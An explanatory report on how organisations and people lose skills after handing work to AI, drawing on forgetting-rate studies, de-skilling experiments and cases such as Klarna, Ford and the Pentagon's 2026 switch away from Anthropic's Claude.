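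A more serious gap is that the published results give the share of employers that rehired, but don't show how many of the others wanted to take work back and couldn't.

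## How fast organisations and people lose skills they stop using

An organisation may be unable to take a function back because its people no longer know how to run it. The surveys of employers did not test for this. Economists have measured how fast experience fades in shipyards, an aircraft plant and ambulance companies, and other researchers have begun to test what people can do without an AI system after working with one.

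### Learning curves and forgetting rates

The first planes off a production line take far more work than later ones. In 1936 T. P. Wright noticed that the inputs needed to build an aircraft fell by about 20% each time a manufacturer's total output doubled. Economists write this learning curve as

*L* = *A* × *E*^(−*b*),

where *L* is the labour needed for the next unit, *A* is the labour needed for the first, *E* is the firm's experience and *b* is how strongly experience helps. In the traditional version, *E* is the number of units built so far, so a plane from ten years ago counts as much as one from last month. To allow for forgetting, researchers let old experience shrink:

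*E* this month = *δ* × *E* last month + units built last month.

Here *δ* is the share of its experience that the firm keeps each month. If *δ* is 0.96 and the firm builds ten units a month, its experience cannot rise above 250 units, because at that level it loses as much experience each month as it gains.

Researchers estimate *δ* by finding the value that best explains the labour hours spent on each unit, given the dates the units were finished. This works only if output has varied a good deal over time. If a firm builds at a steady pace, fast learning with some forgetting produces almost the same curve as slower learning with none.

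Argote, Beckman and Epple made the best-known early estimate of how fast organisations lose skills in 1990, using records of the American shipyards that built Liberty ships, a standard cargo ship of the Second World War. They found that a yard kept about 75% of its experience from one month to the next. At that rate, a yard that stopped building would have about 3% left after a year.

The American manufacturer Lockheed provided a better test, because demand for its L-1011 airliner was erratic. Lockheed built 250 of them between 1970 and 1984, with annual output ranging from four to 42. In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard examined the labour hours for 238 of these planes. The hours per plane fell as expected until the 112th, in the fifth year, which took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. Then air travel slumped, Lockheed cut production, and later planes took more hours.

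The hours peaked with the 181st plane, finished in March 1980, when output was high again after a period of low production. Benkard explains that a manufacturer often cannot rehire the workers it laid off and has to train new ones. Lockheed's union contract made this worse because the company had to fill vacancies from its existing staff where it could. One vacancy could set off a chain of moves that put as many as ten people into unfamiliar jobs. An organisation that takes a function back may likewise have its worst year after it starts hiring.

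Benkard estimates that Lockheed kept 96% of its experience each month, which leaves 61% after a year, or between about 57% and 66% allowing for statistical error. A manufacturing problem can also reduce sales. To avoid confusing cause and effect, Benkard bases the estimate on variation in output linked to outside influences such as oil prices and world economic growth. A 1977 strike, the cost of changing the pace of production, and wages and material prices did not explain the rise in hours.

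Part of the rise came from a new version of the plane with a shorter fuselage. Experience with the older versions was only about 70% as useful on the new one, so the first of the new planes needed about 25% more labour than an old one would have. Similarly, if an insurer rewrote its policies and then took claims back, even adjusters who had forgotten nothing would know only part of the job.

### Why the estimates differ

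Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, went back to the original shipyard records in the US National Archives. He found much less forgetting than earlier researchers had, and concluded that the rate of forgetting "may well be zero". In the Financial Times' *How economies forget*, the economist César Hidalgo puts Thompson's estimate at 3% to 6% a month, which he says is roughly 40% to 50% a year. Those monthly rates compound to 31% to 52% a year.

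The table shows how much of its experience an organisation would have left if it stopped the work altogether and the monthly or quarterly rate stayed the same.

| Work and estimate | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty ships, Argote and colleagues: keeps 75% a month | 3% | 0.1% | Under 0.01% |
| Liberty ships, Thompson, as the Financial Times gives it: keeps 94% to 97% a month | 48% to 69% | 23% to 48% | 11% to 33% |
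| Liberty ships, Thompson, if the rate is zero | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| L-1011 airliners, Benkard: keeps 96% a month | 61% | 38% | 23% |
| Ambulance companies, David and Brachet: keep 70% a quarter | 24% | 6% | 1% |

The three estimates for Liberty ships cover the same industry in the same war, so they must differ because of the data and the method. One likely cause is the mix of products. If a yard switches to a ship that is harder to build, its hours go up, and a model that treats all ships as alike will count the increase as forgetting. Thompson controlled for this. The L-1011 figures show the same effect on a smaller scale. Benkard got a monthly retention rate of 95.2% before allowing for the new version of the plane, which would leave 55% after a year instead of 61%.

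How much an organisation forgets also depends on the kind of work it does. According to Benkard, the industries in which researchers had found forgetting by then were aircraft, ships and service franchises. All three depend heavily on labour and individual workers' skill, and have high staff turnover. Forgetting may be slight where a firm's experience has gone mainly into its machines and processes. A claims department is closer to the labour-dependent industries.

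The figures in the two-year and three-year columns are extrapolations, not measurements. Lockheed never stopped building the L-1011, and made four planes even in its slowest year. The model assumes that a firm with no work would keep losing the same proportion of its skill every month. This assumption makes estimation easier but hasn't been tested.

The percentage of experience a firm loses also differs from the percentage of output it loses. With Benkard's estimate of 0.63 for *b*, a firm that has lost 39% of its experience needs 36% more labour per plane. Lockheed's best plane would have taken about 308,000 hours instead of 226,000. After two years without production, a plane would take 85% more labour than before the break, and after three years it would take two and a half times as much as before the break.

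### People who leave and people who stay

Figures on skill loss across a whole firm do not show whether employees became rusty or experienced people left. The difference matters when an organisation wants to take a function back, because it can slow the loss of skill with practice and the loss of people with better pay or conditions.

David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, separated the two with records from ambulance companies in Mississippi. The records covered about 613,000 calls from 1991 to 2005 and identified the paramedic on each call, so they could work out how much experience each paramedic had. They tested whether experience shortened the time from the alert to the patient's arrival at hospital, which averaged 36 minutes. Dispatchers send whichever ambulance is near and free, and patients do not choose their paramedic, so easy cases do not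 go mainly to the best paramedics.

A company as a whole kept about 70% of its experience from one quarter to the next, and about 25% after a year. Using the individual records, David and Brachet found that a company kept about 77% of the experience of paramedics who stayed (35% after a year), but 37% of the experience of those who had left (2% after a year). The companies lost about twice as much experience to turnover as to fading skill.

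The figure for people who had left is less certain. It ranged from 36% to 50% a quarter, depending on what else the researchers controlled for, while the figure for those who stayed ranged from 76% to 80%. The data do not include health outcomes, so they show how quickly paramedics worked but not how well they treated patients.

The earlier research that David and Brachet review suggests that skill loss depends mainly on how well people learned the skill and how long ago they last used it. Speed tends to fade more than accuracy, and skills that involve a fixed sequence of steps, such as following a protocol, fade most.

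Those are also the skills an organisation can most easily write down, so a skill that fades quickly may still be easy to recover, as the bank that took back its savings accounts found. Forgetting rates measure how much an organisation has lost, and should be read alongside how long a newcomer takes to learn the job. David and Brachet add that a firm which fails to record its experience suffers more from both causes of forgetting, because existing staff have nothing to refresh their memory and new staff have nothing to learn from.

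### An accounting firm that stopped using its software

NAV lost knowledge of the systems when the advisers left. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, in work published in 2018 and 2023, studied an accounting firm where the staff stayed but still lost the skill. That case is the closest precedent for withdrawing an AI agent from office work.

For years the firm's software had done its fixed-asset accounting, which keeps track of things a business owns and uses for a long time, such as vans and machines. Suppose a client buys a van for 30,000 and expects to use it for five years. The accountant spreads the price over that period, recording a cost of 6,000 a year. After three years the van is worth 12,000 on paper, and if the client sells it for 15,000, the accountant records a gain of 3,000. This is easy for one van but harder for a long list of assets bought at different times and subject to different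 rules, because somebody has to know which rule applies to which asset.

When the firm stopped using the software, its accountants found that they could no longer do this work without it. They had not noticed earlier because the accounts were correct and the clients got what they had paid for, so neither the accountants nor their managers had a reason to check whether anyone could still do the calculations.

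The researchers describe a vicious circle in which relying on the software made the accountants and the firm complacent. The accountants paid less attention to what it was doing, did less to keep up their own knowledge and looked less critically at the results. As their skill declined, they had to rely on the software more and were less able to tell that anything was wrong.

This case study shows that keeping staff is not enough to ensure that a firm can take a function back. An insurer could keep all its adjusters and still struggle to take back claims decisions if none of them had decided a claim in years. The study covers a single firm, so it does not show how often or how quickly such losses happen.

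Skill loss can make the automation look better. Heydari (2026), in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*, gives an example in which people score 90 with AI and 80 alone, and later score 85 and 70. The work has got worse, but the advantage of using AI has grown from 10 points to 15. A manager who looked only at that advantage would see a reason to use the AI system more.

### Testing people after they have used AI

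The best-known evidence that experienced professionals lose skill after using AI comes from Poland, where Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors who perform colonoscopies to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Four centres had introduced an AI system that points out possible growths on the screen. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

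According to Catrinescu's summary, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the system arrived and in 22.4% afterwards. If the two groups of patients were equally likely to have adenomas, the doctors missed them in about 60 more patients per 1,000 after the system arrived. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the fall.

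That assumption is the study's main weakness. The study did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, and it is not fully clear why doctors still examined some patients without AI once the system was in use. If those patients were healthier on average than the earlier ones, the doctors would have found fewer adenomas even with no loss of skill. The size of the fall is also uncertain, with a range of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

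Even if the fall is real, it may reflect a change of habit more than a loss of ability. A doctor used to a system that highlights growths may look less carefully without it, and might recover quickly after learning that they had missed one. Catrinescu notes that three months is too short for many such mistakes to be discovered.

Experiments on AI advice suggest that habit can matter a lot. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro ran five experiments with 3,132 people, using questions designed so that the AI system's advice was nearly always wrong. In one experiment, people answered "I don't know" or similar 35% of the time without AI, and 1% of the time when its advice appeared automatically. Across the experiments that did not reward accuracy, people with AI were right about a third as often as people without it, but much more confident. Paying people to be accurate helped, so the researchers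 concluded that AI had changed people's willingness to use their judgement, not their ability. They did not test advice that is usually right, which is what most organisations would use.

People who are still learning a skill may never acquire it. Bastani and colleagues gave nearly 1,000 high-school students practice problems, followed by an exam without AI. During practice, one group could use OpenAI's GPT-4 model as they liked, a second used it as a tutor that held back solutions and prompted students to work them out, and a third had no AI.

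| Group | Practice problems, compared with no AI | Exam without AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Free use of the model | 48% better | 17% worse |
| Tutor that held back solutions | 127% better | About the same |

The researchers assigned students at random, so their study is much stronger evidence of cause than the Polish one. Both groups had the same model, which also shows that the damage depends on how people use it. But the students were learning school material over one course and had no existing skill to lose.

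Shen and Tamkin ran a similar experiment in 2026 with 52 programmers, most of them junior, who had to complete tasks with a software library they did not know. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50% in a quiz straight afterwards, compared with 67% for those who could not. The group with the assistant finished the tasks only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in quiz scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people need to check an AI agent's work. Programmers who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who had it write everything.

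The experiment was small and covered a single session. A programmer who did badly in the quiz might have learned the library well over the following month. The results still support part of Catrinescu's assumption that juniors become seniors only through unassisted practice. A weaker version of the assumption fits better, because the students with the restricted tutor learned as much as those without AI.

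Many trials of AI at work do not measure these effects. In MASAI, a large trial of breast-cancer screening, radiologists who used AI read 44% fewer scans in total and found about as many cancers as radiologists without it. Heydari points out that this result supports the new way of working but does not show how years of it will affect the radiologists' own skill. A hospital could reasonably adopt the system on this evidence without knowing whether its radiologists could later go back to working without AI.

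### How quickly skill returns

Much less is known about recovery than about loss. The Polish researchers did not follow the doctors through a period without the AI system, and the other two experiments ended with the exam and the quiz. As Heydari observes, an organisation can reassign a task to a person at once, but doing so does not immediately restore the skill to do it.

The figures below are rough calculations from Benkard's L-1011 estimates, using his monthly rate of 96% and his value of *b*. They assume that a firm has built planes at a steady rate for many years, stops completely, and then starts again at its old rate.

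| Length of the break | Extra labour per plane at the restart | Time until the extra labour falls below 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 36% | 25 months |
| Two years | 85% | 37 months |
| Three years | 152% | 42 months |

After a one-year break, recovery takes about two years. It is fastest at the beginning, and a year after the restart the extra labour is down to 19%. Longer breaks require much more labour but do not lengthen the recovery in proportion, because by then the firm has lost most of its old experience and is close to starting afresh.

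The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because it treats relearning as first-time learning. Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of syllables in the 1880s and showed that relearning forgotten material takes less effort than learning it the first time. People who once did a job should therefore recover their skills faster than the table implies, though new recruits do not have this advantage. The calculation is also too optimistic in another respect, because a firm that has lost its staff cannot return to its old rate of production on the first day.

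Organisations have been slow to recover abilities they gave up, although lost skill is seldom the only reason. When Polaroid's last film factory, in the Netherlands, was about to close in 2008, the entrepreneur Florian Kaps took it over with the original machines and a small group of experienced employees. According to the Financial Times, his company still needed years to make good colour film. The same article describes how the United States relied on Russian spacecraft for nearly a decade after it retired the Space Shuttle in 2011. That is a weaker example, because NASA was paying companies to develop new spacecraft, not trying to fly the Shuttle again.

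### From individual skill to a whole department

Nobody has measured what happens when a department hands all its work to AI agents for several years and then takes it back. The firms in the production studies kept working throughout, and the Polish doctors still performed colonoscopies every week. Adjusters whose insurer had given every claim to agents would get no practice, so their skills could fade faster than these studies suggest.

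The ambulance figures can be used to illustrate how much more experience an organisation loses when it dismisses staff. Suppose an insurer has 40 equally experienced adjusters whose experience fades at the same rates as the paramedics' did, though no one has tested this. If all 40 stayed but handled no claims, the department would have 35% of its experience left after a year. If the insurer kept ten and dismissed 30, it would have about 10% left. If it then rehired 15 of them, and their skills had faded no faster than their colleagues', it would have about 23%.

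A department's ability can also decline more or less than the skills of its individual members. In most claims departments, a senior adjuster reviews difficult decisions, so one person's mistake can be caught before it reaches the customer. This works as long as the senior has kept the skill that the junior lacks. If both have spent two years approving an agent's decisions, the same skills will probably have weakened in both, and the review will catch fewer mistakes than it used to.

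Heydari notes that delegation can reduce people's practice in doing the work while they become more skilled at supervising it. Insurance adjusters might learn to recognise the mistakes an agent typically makes but be out of practice at negotiating with a claimant's lawyer. They would look competent while the agents were running, and the insurer would find out how much skill they had lost only by giving them claims to settle without the agents.

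## Companies that returned work from AI to people

Few companies are known to have handed a function back to staff after AI had been running it. News reports about AI reversals mostly mention the same four: the payments company Klarna, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, Ford and IBM. Much less work moved from AI back to people at these companies than the headlines suggest, and there is no sign that any did at IBM.

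### Klarna's customer service

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers buy now and pay later, used about 3,000 customer service agents before it launched an AI assistant in February 2024. Outside service companies employed all of them, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski explained in CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*. The assistant, which runs on OpenAI's technology, handled two-thirds of customers' chats. Klarna then needed only a little over 2,000 agents, and expected to pay its suppliers $40 million less that year.

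Siemiatkowski has since said that nobody lost their job, because the human agents moved to the suppliers' other clients. The trade site CX Dive reports this without a comment from any supplier, and Klarna may not know what happened to the suppliers' staff.

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had focused too much on cost and ended up with "lower quality". He did not say what had gone wrong. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) cites a test by the technology writer Gergely Orosz, who found that the assistant recited Klarna's documents accurately and quickly passed him to a person. His test suggests that the assistant was more limited than unreliable.

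Klarna announced that customers would always be able to reach a person, and started recruiting its own human agents. At that point it had two, both freelancers who chose their own hours, could work from anywhere in Sweden and earned at least 400 kronor (about $41), presumably per hour. By September, Siemiatkowski was saying that Klarna "probably over indexed" on cutting costs, and its jobs site listed just over two dozen vacancies, according to Reuters' *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025).

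PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that Klarna hoped these recruits would eventually replace the few thousand agents at its suppliers. This is backsourcing in the ordinary sense, moving work from one group of people to another, and it did not take chats back from the AI assistant. In an interview quoted by OODA Loop, Siemiatkowski said the assistant was still handling about 1.3 million requests a month. By November 2025 it was doing the work of 853 agents, up from 700 at the beginning of the year, according to CXM (2025), so its workload grew during the supposed reversal.

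Klarna could probably go back to people. Its suppliers still had staff who answered Klarna's customers every day and could train others. To replace the AI assistant, they would need 853 more agents, roughly 40% on top of the 2,000 or so they provided in 2024. Klarna's $40 million saving on 700 agents works out at about $57,000 each, so the additional agents would cost about $49 million a year. Klarna spent $203 million on customer service and operations in 2024, according to Fintech Takes, so its bill would rise by about a quarter.

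Klarna now also recruits human agents from among its customers, who already know how the product works from using it. Siemiatkowski says customers' satisfaction with these agents is "through the roof", though he gave no figures. An insurer couldn't easily do the same, because making a claim teaches people little about how to judge one.

### The jobs Klarna did not refill

Outside customer service, Klarna kept its AI systems and let its workforce shrink. It stopped recruiting in late 2023 and did not replace most people who resigned. In May 2025 a spokesperson told Ivanova that this policy still applied to everyone except the freelance agents. Computer Weekly reports that the workforce fell from about 5,500 to under 3,000, with AI taking on the leavers' work. Klarna reported that at the end of 2025 its headcount was 49% lower than three years earlier and its revenue 104% higher. In early 2026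 Siemiatkowski said he expected fewer than 2,000 employees by 2030.

Klarna is the best-documented case of a company that kept the AI instead of reversing course, but AI may not explain all of the fall in its costs and headcount. Its customer service and operations costs fell by $47 million in 2023, before the assistant existed, and by $37 million in 2024. Siemiatkowski sometimes says headcount fell from 7,000 to 3,000. The 7,000 figure is high enough that it may include some of the roughly 800 people Klarna laid off for financial reasons in 2022.

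Taking this work back would be much harder than adding customer service agents. The employees left one by one over more than two years, and no supplier has a team that knows their old jobs. If Catrinescu is right about voluntary departures, the most experienced people were the most likely to leave. But Klarna has shown no wish to refill the jobs, so we can't tell from its case whether it could.

### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

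In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank told Australia's Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 jobs. Half were in customer service, where a voice bot would answer incoming calls, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank said the bot would handle simple queries.

The union took the bank to Australia's workplace tribunal in August, complaining that the bank was not being open about the number of calls. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots* reports the union's account that calls were rising and the bank had to offer overtime and put team leaders on the phones. Both accounts could be true if the bot answered 2,000 calls a week but the number of calls customers made rose by more than that.

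The bank's figure was a weak argument for the cuts in any case. Two thousand calls a week divided among 45 people is about nine a day each, or one every 50 minutes. Unless the calls were very long, that isn't enough work to fill 45 jobs.

The bank reversed 45 of the job cuts on 21 August. It said it had not considered "all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant, as HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs* reports. It apologised and let the 45 workers choose whether to stay in their current jobs, move to another part of the bank or leave. The reversal did not require the bank to switch off the voice bot, and it did not cover the other 45 cuts.

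The employees still had their jobs when the bank reversed its decision, although some later accounts make this sound like a return to people. The American Bazaar's *Companies reverse AI-driven layoffs as human workers return* (2026) describes the bank as having replaced the employees and then restored its staffing. Because the employees had not left, the bank could offer them their current jobs without recruiting or retraining anyone, and the weeks since July were too short for anyone to lose much skill. Apart from overtime and the dispute itself, the reversal cost the bank little more than the savings it had hoped for. The union said the employees had spent weeks not knowing whether they could pay their bills.

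The case is a good argument for keeping people on until an AI system has been shown to work. It also shows that somebody outside management may have to point out the problem. The staff knew they were working overtime, and they could take the problem to a union and a tribunal.

### Ford's experienced engineers

Ford added more than 350 experienced specialists "through internal promotions or new talent", according to a company statement that Rosenholtz quotes in full in *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*. This took about three years, and not all of the specialists were former employees, although many headlines in June 2026 said that Ford had rehired 350 engineers because its AI had failed. On its website, Ford (2026) says it hired "roughly 300 veteran engineers". The two figures would be consistent if about 50 of the specialists were promoted internally, but Ford has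 not given a breakdown.

The story came from a call with reporters on 24 June. According to TTNews' *Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors as AI Falls Short*, many of the 350 people had worked at Ford before and others came from its suppliers. Ford has not published how many were former employees.

It is also unclear how much work Ford had handed to AI. Chief operating officer Kumar Galhotra said the company had relied "more and more on automated quality systems" without getting the results it wanted. Charles Poon, who runs hardware engineering, said Ford had wrongly expected that giving its design requirements to an AI system would produce a good product. The Next Web's *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers* (2026) adds that experienced people had left before they could pass on what they knew, so the AI tools learned from poor information. Poon was vague about why they left. Ford has cut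 about 5,300 salaried jobs since 2020, but it has not said that it dismissed these engineers to make way for AI.

Ford began adding engineers around 2023, so the tools that first disappointed it must be older than most AI agents. The case is therefore weak evidence of how well a current agent would do the job. It is more useful as evidence of the value of human expertise, since Ford needed experienced people to improve both its AI and its cars.

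The engineers now run compulsory weekly reviews to look for faults in a design before it reaches a factory. They also train junior colleagues and reprogram the AI tools. Ford has kept and expanded its AI. One system uses smartphones to photograph hoses and electrical connections on the assembly line, and alerts a worker when something looks wrong. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers* that this system runs in 33 plants with more than 1,000 cameras. Ford also added over 100,000 automated software tests that use AI, and a team of 40 people to check software quality.

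Ford's quality has improved by at least one measure. In the research firm J.D. Power's survey of problems in the first 90 days of ownership, Ford rose from 10th among mainstream brands in 2025 to first in 2026. Owners reported 152 problems per 100 vehicles, 41 fewer than a year earlier. But Ford had also replaced about two-thirds of its senior leaders in engineering, manufacturing and supply, merged several departments and involved suppliers earlier. The biggest improvement was in in-car screens and software, where the new software tests may have mattered more than the hardware engineers.

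The cost of the original mistake is just as hard to separate. Recalls were costing Ford $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024, but Ford has not said how much of this it blames on AI. In the first half of 2026 it issued 51 recalls covering more than 11 million vehicles. Galhotra describes recalls as a lagging indicator because they mostly concern cars designed before the changes. Chief executive Jim Farley says lower warranty and recall costs are already worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Rosenholtz credits the returning engineers with that saving, but Farley was speaking about quality in general.

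### IBM and McDonald's

IBM appears in many lists of companies that changed their minds about AI, apparently because it automated part of its human resources department and later announced plans to triple entry-level hiring in the United States. These decisions are separate, since a company can automate one department and hire beginners in others. According to The American Bazaar, IBM's AI successfully handles most routine HR requests, and people deal with those that need judgement. There is no evidence that HR staff have started answering the routine requests again, which would be a reversal.

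The hiring could still make a later reversal easier by keeping up the supply of future senior staff, which AI reduces in Catrinescu's model. This would help IBM's HR department only if some of the beginners learned to do HR work without the AI system.

McDonald's is a clearer case of a company giving up on an AI system. It tried automated ordering at its drive-throughs for three years, then stopped. Ivanova mentions mistakes such as an order for 260 Chicken McNuggets and an attempt to put bacon on ice cream. Ejodame and Oshri would expect this work to return to people easily, since newcomers can quickly learn to take orders from a set menu. A restaurant also has other staff on site who know the menu.

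### How the cases compare

| Company and work | Time before it changed course | People who did the work afterwards | What stayed automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klarna, customer service | 15 months | Suppliers' agents and a few freelancers | Two-thirds of chats |
| Klarna, other jobs | No reversal | Remaining employees | Work of many who left |
| Commonwealth Bank, phone enquiries | Weeks | The same employees | Not clear |
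| Ford, quality control | Not known; engineers added over three years | Former employees, suppliers' engineers and promoted staff | Inspection and software tests |
| IBM, HR requests | No reversal | HR staff, for difficult requests | Most routine requests |
| McDonald's, drive-through orders | Three years | Restaurant staff | Nothing from the trial |

Klarna and Ford ended up using both AI and people. No company in the table returned a large, skilled function to people after AI had run it alone for years.

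The companies that wanted people to do the work could readily find them. Commonwealth Bank's employees had not left, Klarna's suppliers still served its customers, and Ford could recruit from an industry full of engineers. JP Morgan Chase had a similar advantage when it took its IT back from IBM.

Managers at Ford and Commonwealth Bank misjudged what their employees contributed. Experts whom Bussewitz interviewed say this is common because companies often document their procedures poorly, and job descriptions leave out much of what employees do. A company may therefore discover what it needs to rebuild only after the workers who could have explained it have left.

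The terms on which people return also affect the cost. Brooks Holtom, a management professor at Georgetown University, advises people whose former employer asks them back to seek a renewable one-year contract, with a payment if the job ends early. Klarna's freelancers have no set hours, which keeps the company's commitment small. Commonwealth Bank's employees could stay in their existing jobs. Ford has not published the terms it offered.

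### What the news leaves out

Companies announce that they have automated something, as Klarna did, but rarely that the system still works two years later. It makes a better story when a company that once boasted about AI changes its mind. A list of AI reversals would leave out systems still in use, such as the one that automatically settles about half of Allianz's German pet insurance claims.

Failed attempts to return work from AI to people are even less visible. A company that can't find enough people to do the work has nothing to announce. It may keep the AI system and put up with its mistakes, or quietly stop offering the service. Shareholders may also have welcomed the original job cuts, which would give managers another reason not to admit that they regret them.

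Suppose 100 companies hand customer service to AI agents. Eighty are content, ten take the work back, and ten want it back but can't get it. If journalists cover only five of these companies, all of which took the work back, readers may conclude that AI often fails and that companies can always recover, even though most of the 100 were content and half of those that wanted the work back could not get it.

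Retelling distorts these cases further. The OECD's *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures Lead to Recalls* (2026) is an entry in a database of AI incidents drawn from news articles. Its title describes hiring and promotion as rehiring, and attributes recalls to AI more directly than Ford has. Researchers who counted reversals from such a database would include Ford as a company that returned work to people, and could count Klarna and IBM the same way, although AI kept most of its work at both.

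## What happened when an AI supplier was cut off

Klarna, Ford and the Commonwealth Bank chose when to change course on AI, but in 2026 the US president and defense secretary ordered Defense Department staff to stop using Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Officials, contractors and judges described the change as it happened, so it can be timed.

The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the two sides could not agree.

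Under a direct order, the department moved the work to AI models from other companies. Staff had to do some tasks by hand, but the rest of the work did not return to people.

### Seven months from the order to the exit

The department began using Claude in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). That November, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and the data company Palantir agreed to offer the model to defence and intelligence agencies on a network certified for classified information. So the department had relied on Claude for classified work for less than 16 months when the order to cut off Anthropic came.

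On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Hegseth gave Anthropic six months to hand its services over to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, so the Defense Department had to replace Anthropic's model while using it in a war.

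| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the order |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump orders agencies to stop; Hegseth sets a six-month limit | 0 |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk | 4 |
| 6 March | First memo gives units 180 days to remove Claude | 7 |
| 17 March | An official says the transition will take more than a month to start | 18 |
| 2 April | Second memo restarts the 180 days | 34 |
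| 8 June | Tests of replacement models are still going on | 101 |
| 27 August | Hegseth's original limit expires | 181 |
| 10 September | An official says about 90% of the work has moved | 195 |
| 25 September | An appeals court upholds the designation | 210 |
| 29 September | The limit in the second memo expires | 214 |
| 5 October | An official says the department has stopped using Anthropic's products | 220 |

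News reports disagree about how late the department was. Genbeta's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a Spanish account of the BBC's reporting, describes a delay of more than a month past the end of August. A Korean article that also cites the BBC, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), gives a delay of about two months. The longer figure is wrong, because 5 October was 39 days after Hegseth's original deadline.

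The deadline also moved. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, set it at 2 September in the first memo. Breaking Defense (2026) obtained the second memo, which is almost identical but counts the 180 days from 2 April, so its deadline is 29 September. An official website for reporting compliance gives the same date. The department was 39 days late by Hegseth's original deadline, 33 by the first memo's and six by the second's.

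These figures are upper limits, since use may have ended before the official confirmed it. But it can't have ended much earlier, because former officials and contractors told the BBC that the department was still using Claude in late September for research, intelligence analysis and operations against Iran. According to Genbeta, nobody has explained the delay.

### Early estimates

People who knew the systems gave very different estimates of how long the change would take. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir called it "simple" to remove one model and install another, and the magazine estimated that the swap itself would take minutes. In a Reuters report carried by Air Force Times, a contractor expected that recertifying the changed systems for military use could take months. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security,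 thought certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaced an old one.

These estimates are compatible because they cover different parts of the job. Installing a model is quick if the computers and the network are ready. Somebody then has to show that the new model is safe to use with secret information, connect it to other software and teach people to work with it. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said in March that it would take more than a month even to begin moving away from the Anthropic products used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

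The change took about seven months, much less than Saunders had expected. One possible reason is that the department kept many of its existing systems and changed only the model inside them. Officials may also have hurried approvals that would normally have waited in a queue. The department declined to discuss the details with Scientific American, so it is hard to say how much each mattered.

Davies could also grant exemptions allowing use after the deadline for critical work with "no viable alternative", according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). Units requesting one had to submit a plan for limiting the risk. If she granted any, some of the late use was within the rules.

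### Approvals, workflows and habits

The department had many places to look for Claude. According to CBS News, the first memo covered key national security systems, including those for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Companies working for the department also had to remove Anthropic's products from that work within 180 days.

Each replacement model needed security approval before it could run on a classified network. Until shortly before the dispute, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to be on those networks, so the department had no approved substitute. Within hours of Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply one, but in June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at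 Georgetown University, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office on a classified network "takes months and months and months".

Rebuilding the software around the model was a separate job. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses to analyse intelligence and choose targets, contained many prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) that developers had written with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A person Reuters interviewed said Palantir had to put another model into Maven and rebuild parts of the system. Developers elsewhere in the department were about to lose the agents they had made to search large amounts of data, and the programming tool they had used to make them.

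The more places an organisation has connected a model to, the more work it takes to switch to another one. The Pentagon had to go through its systems piece by piece, and individual users had built many of the workflows for their own jobs.

Those users also had to learn how the new models go wrong. People who had worked with Claude for months knew which prompts it handled badly and which answers needed checking. Kahn worried that they would keep looking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. She expected the most skilled users to struggle most, since they had built the most around Claude's strengths. Nobody has published error rates from before and after the switch, so we can't tell whether she was right.

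Some tasks went back to people for a while. An official told Reuters that staff were using tools such as Microsoft Excel to search large datasets by hand, which Claude had done before. The official called the change wasteful. The department could do this because its staff still knew what they were looking for. Kahn describes Claude's role there as closer to a chatbot than to an agent acting alone. Claude summarised information for people who made the decisions, and it could not launch a weapon.

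### Staff who hoped the order would not last

Many users did not want to give Claude up. One contractor said the department's IT staff hated the decision because they "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". The contractor also considered Claude the best model and said xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Other staff complied because, in one official's words, "no one wants to end their career over this".

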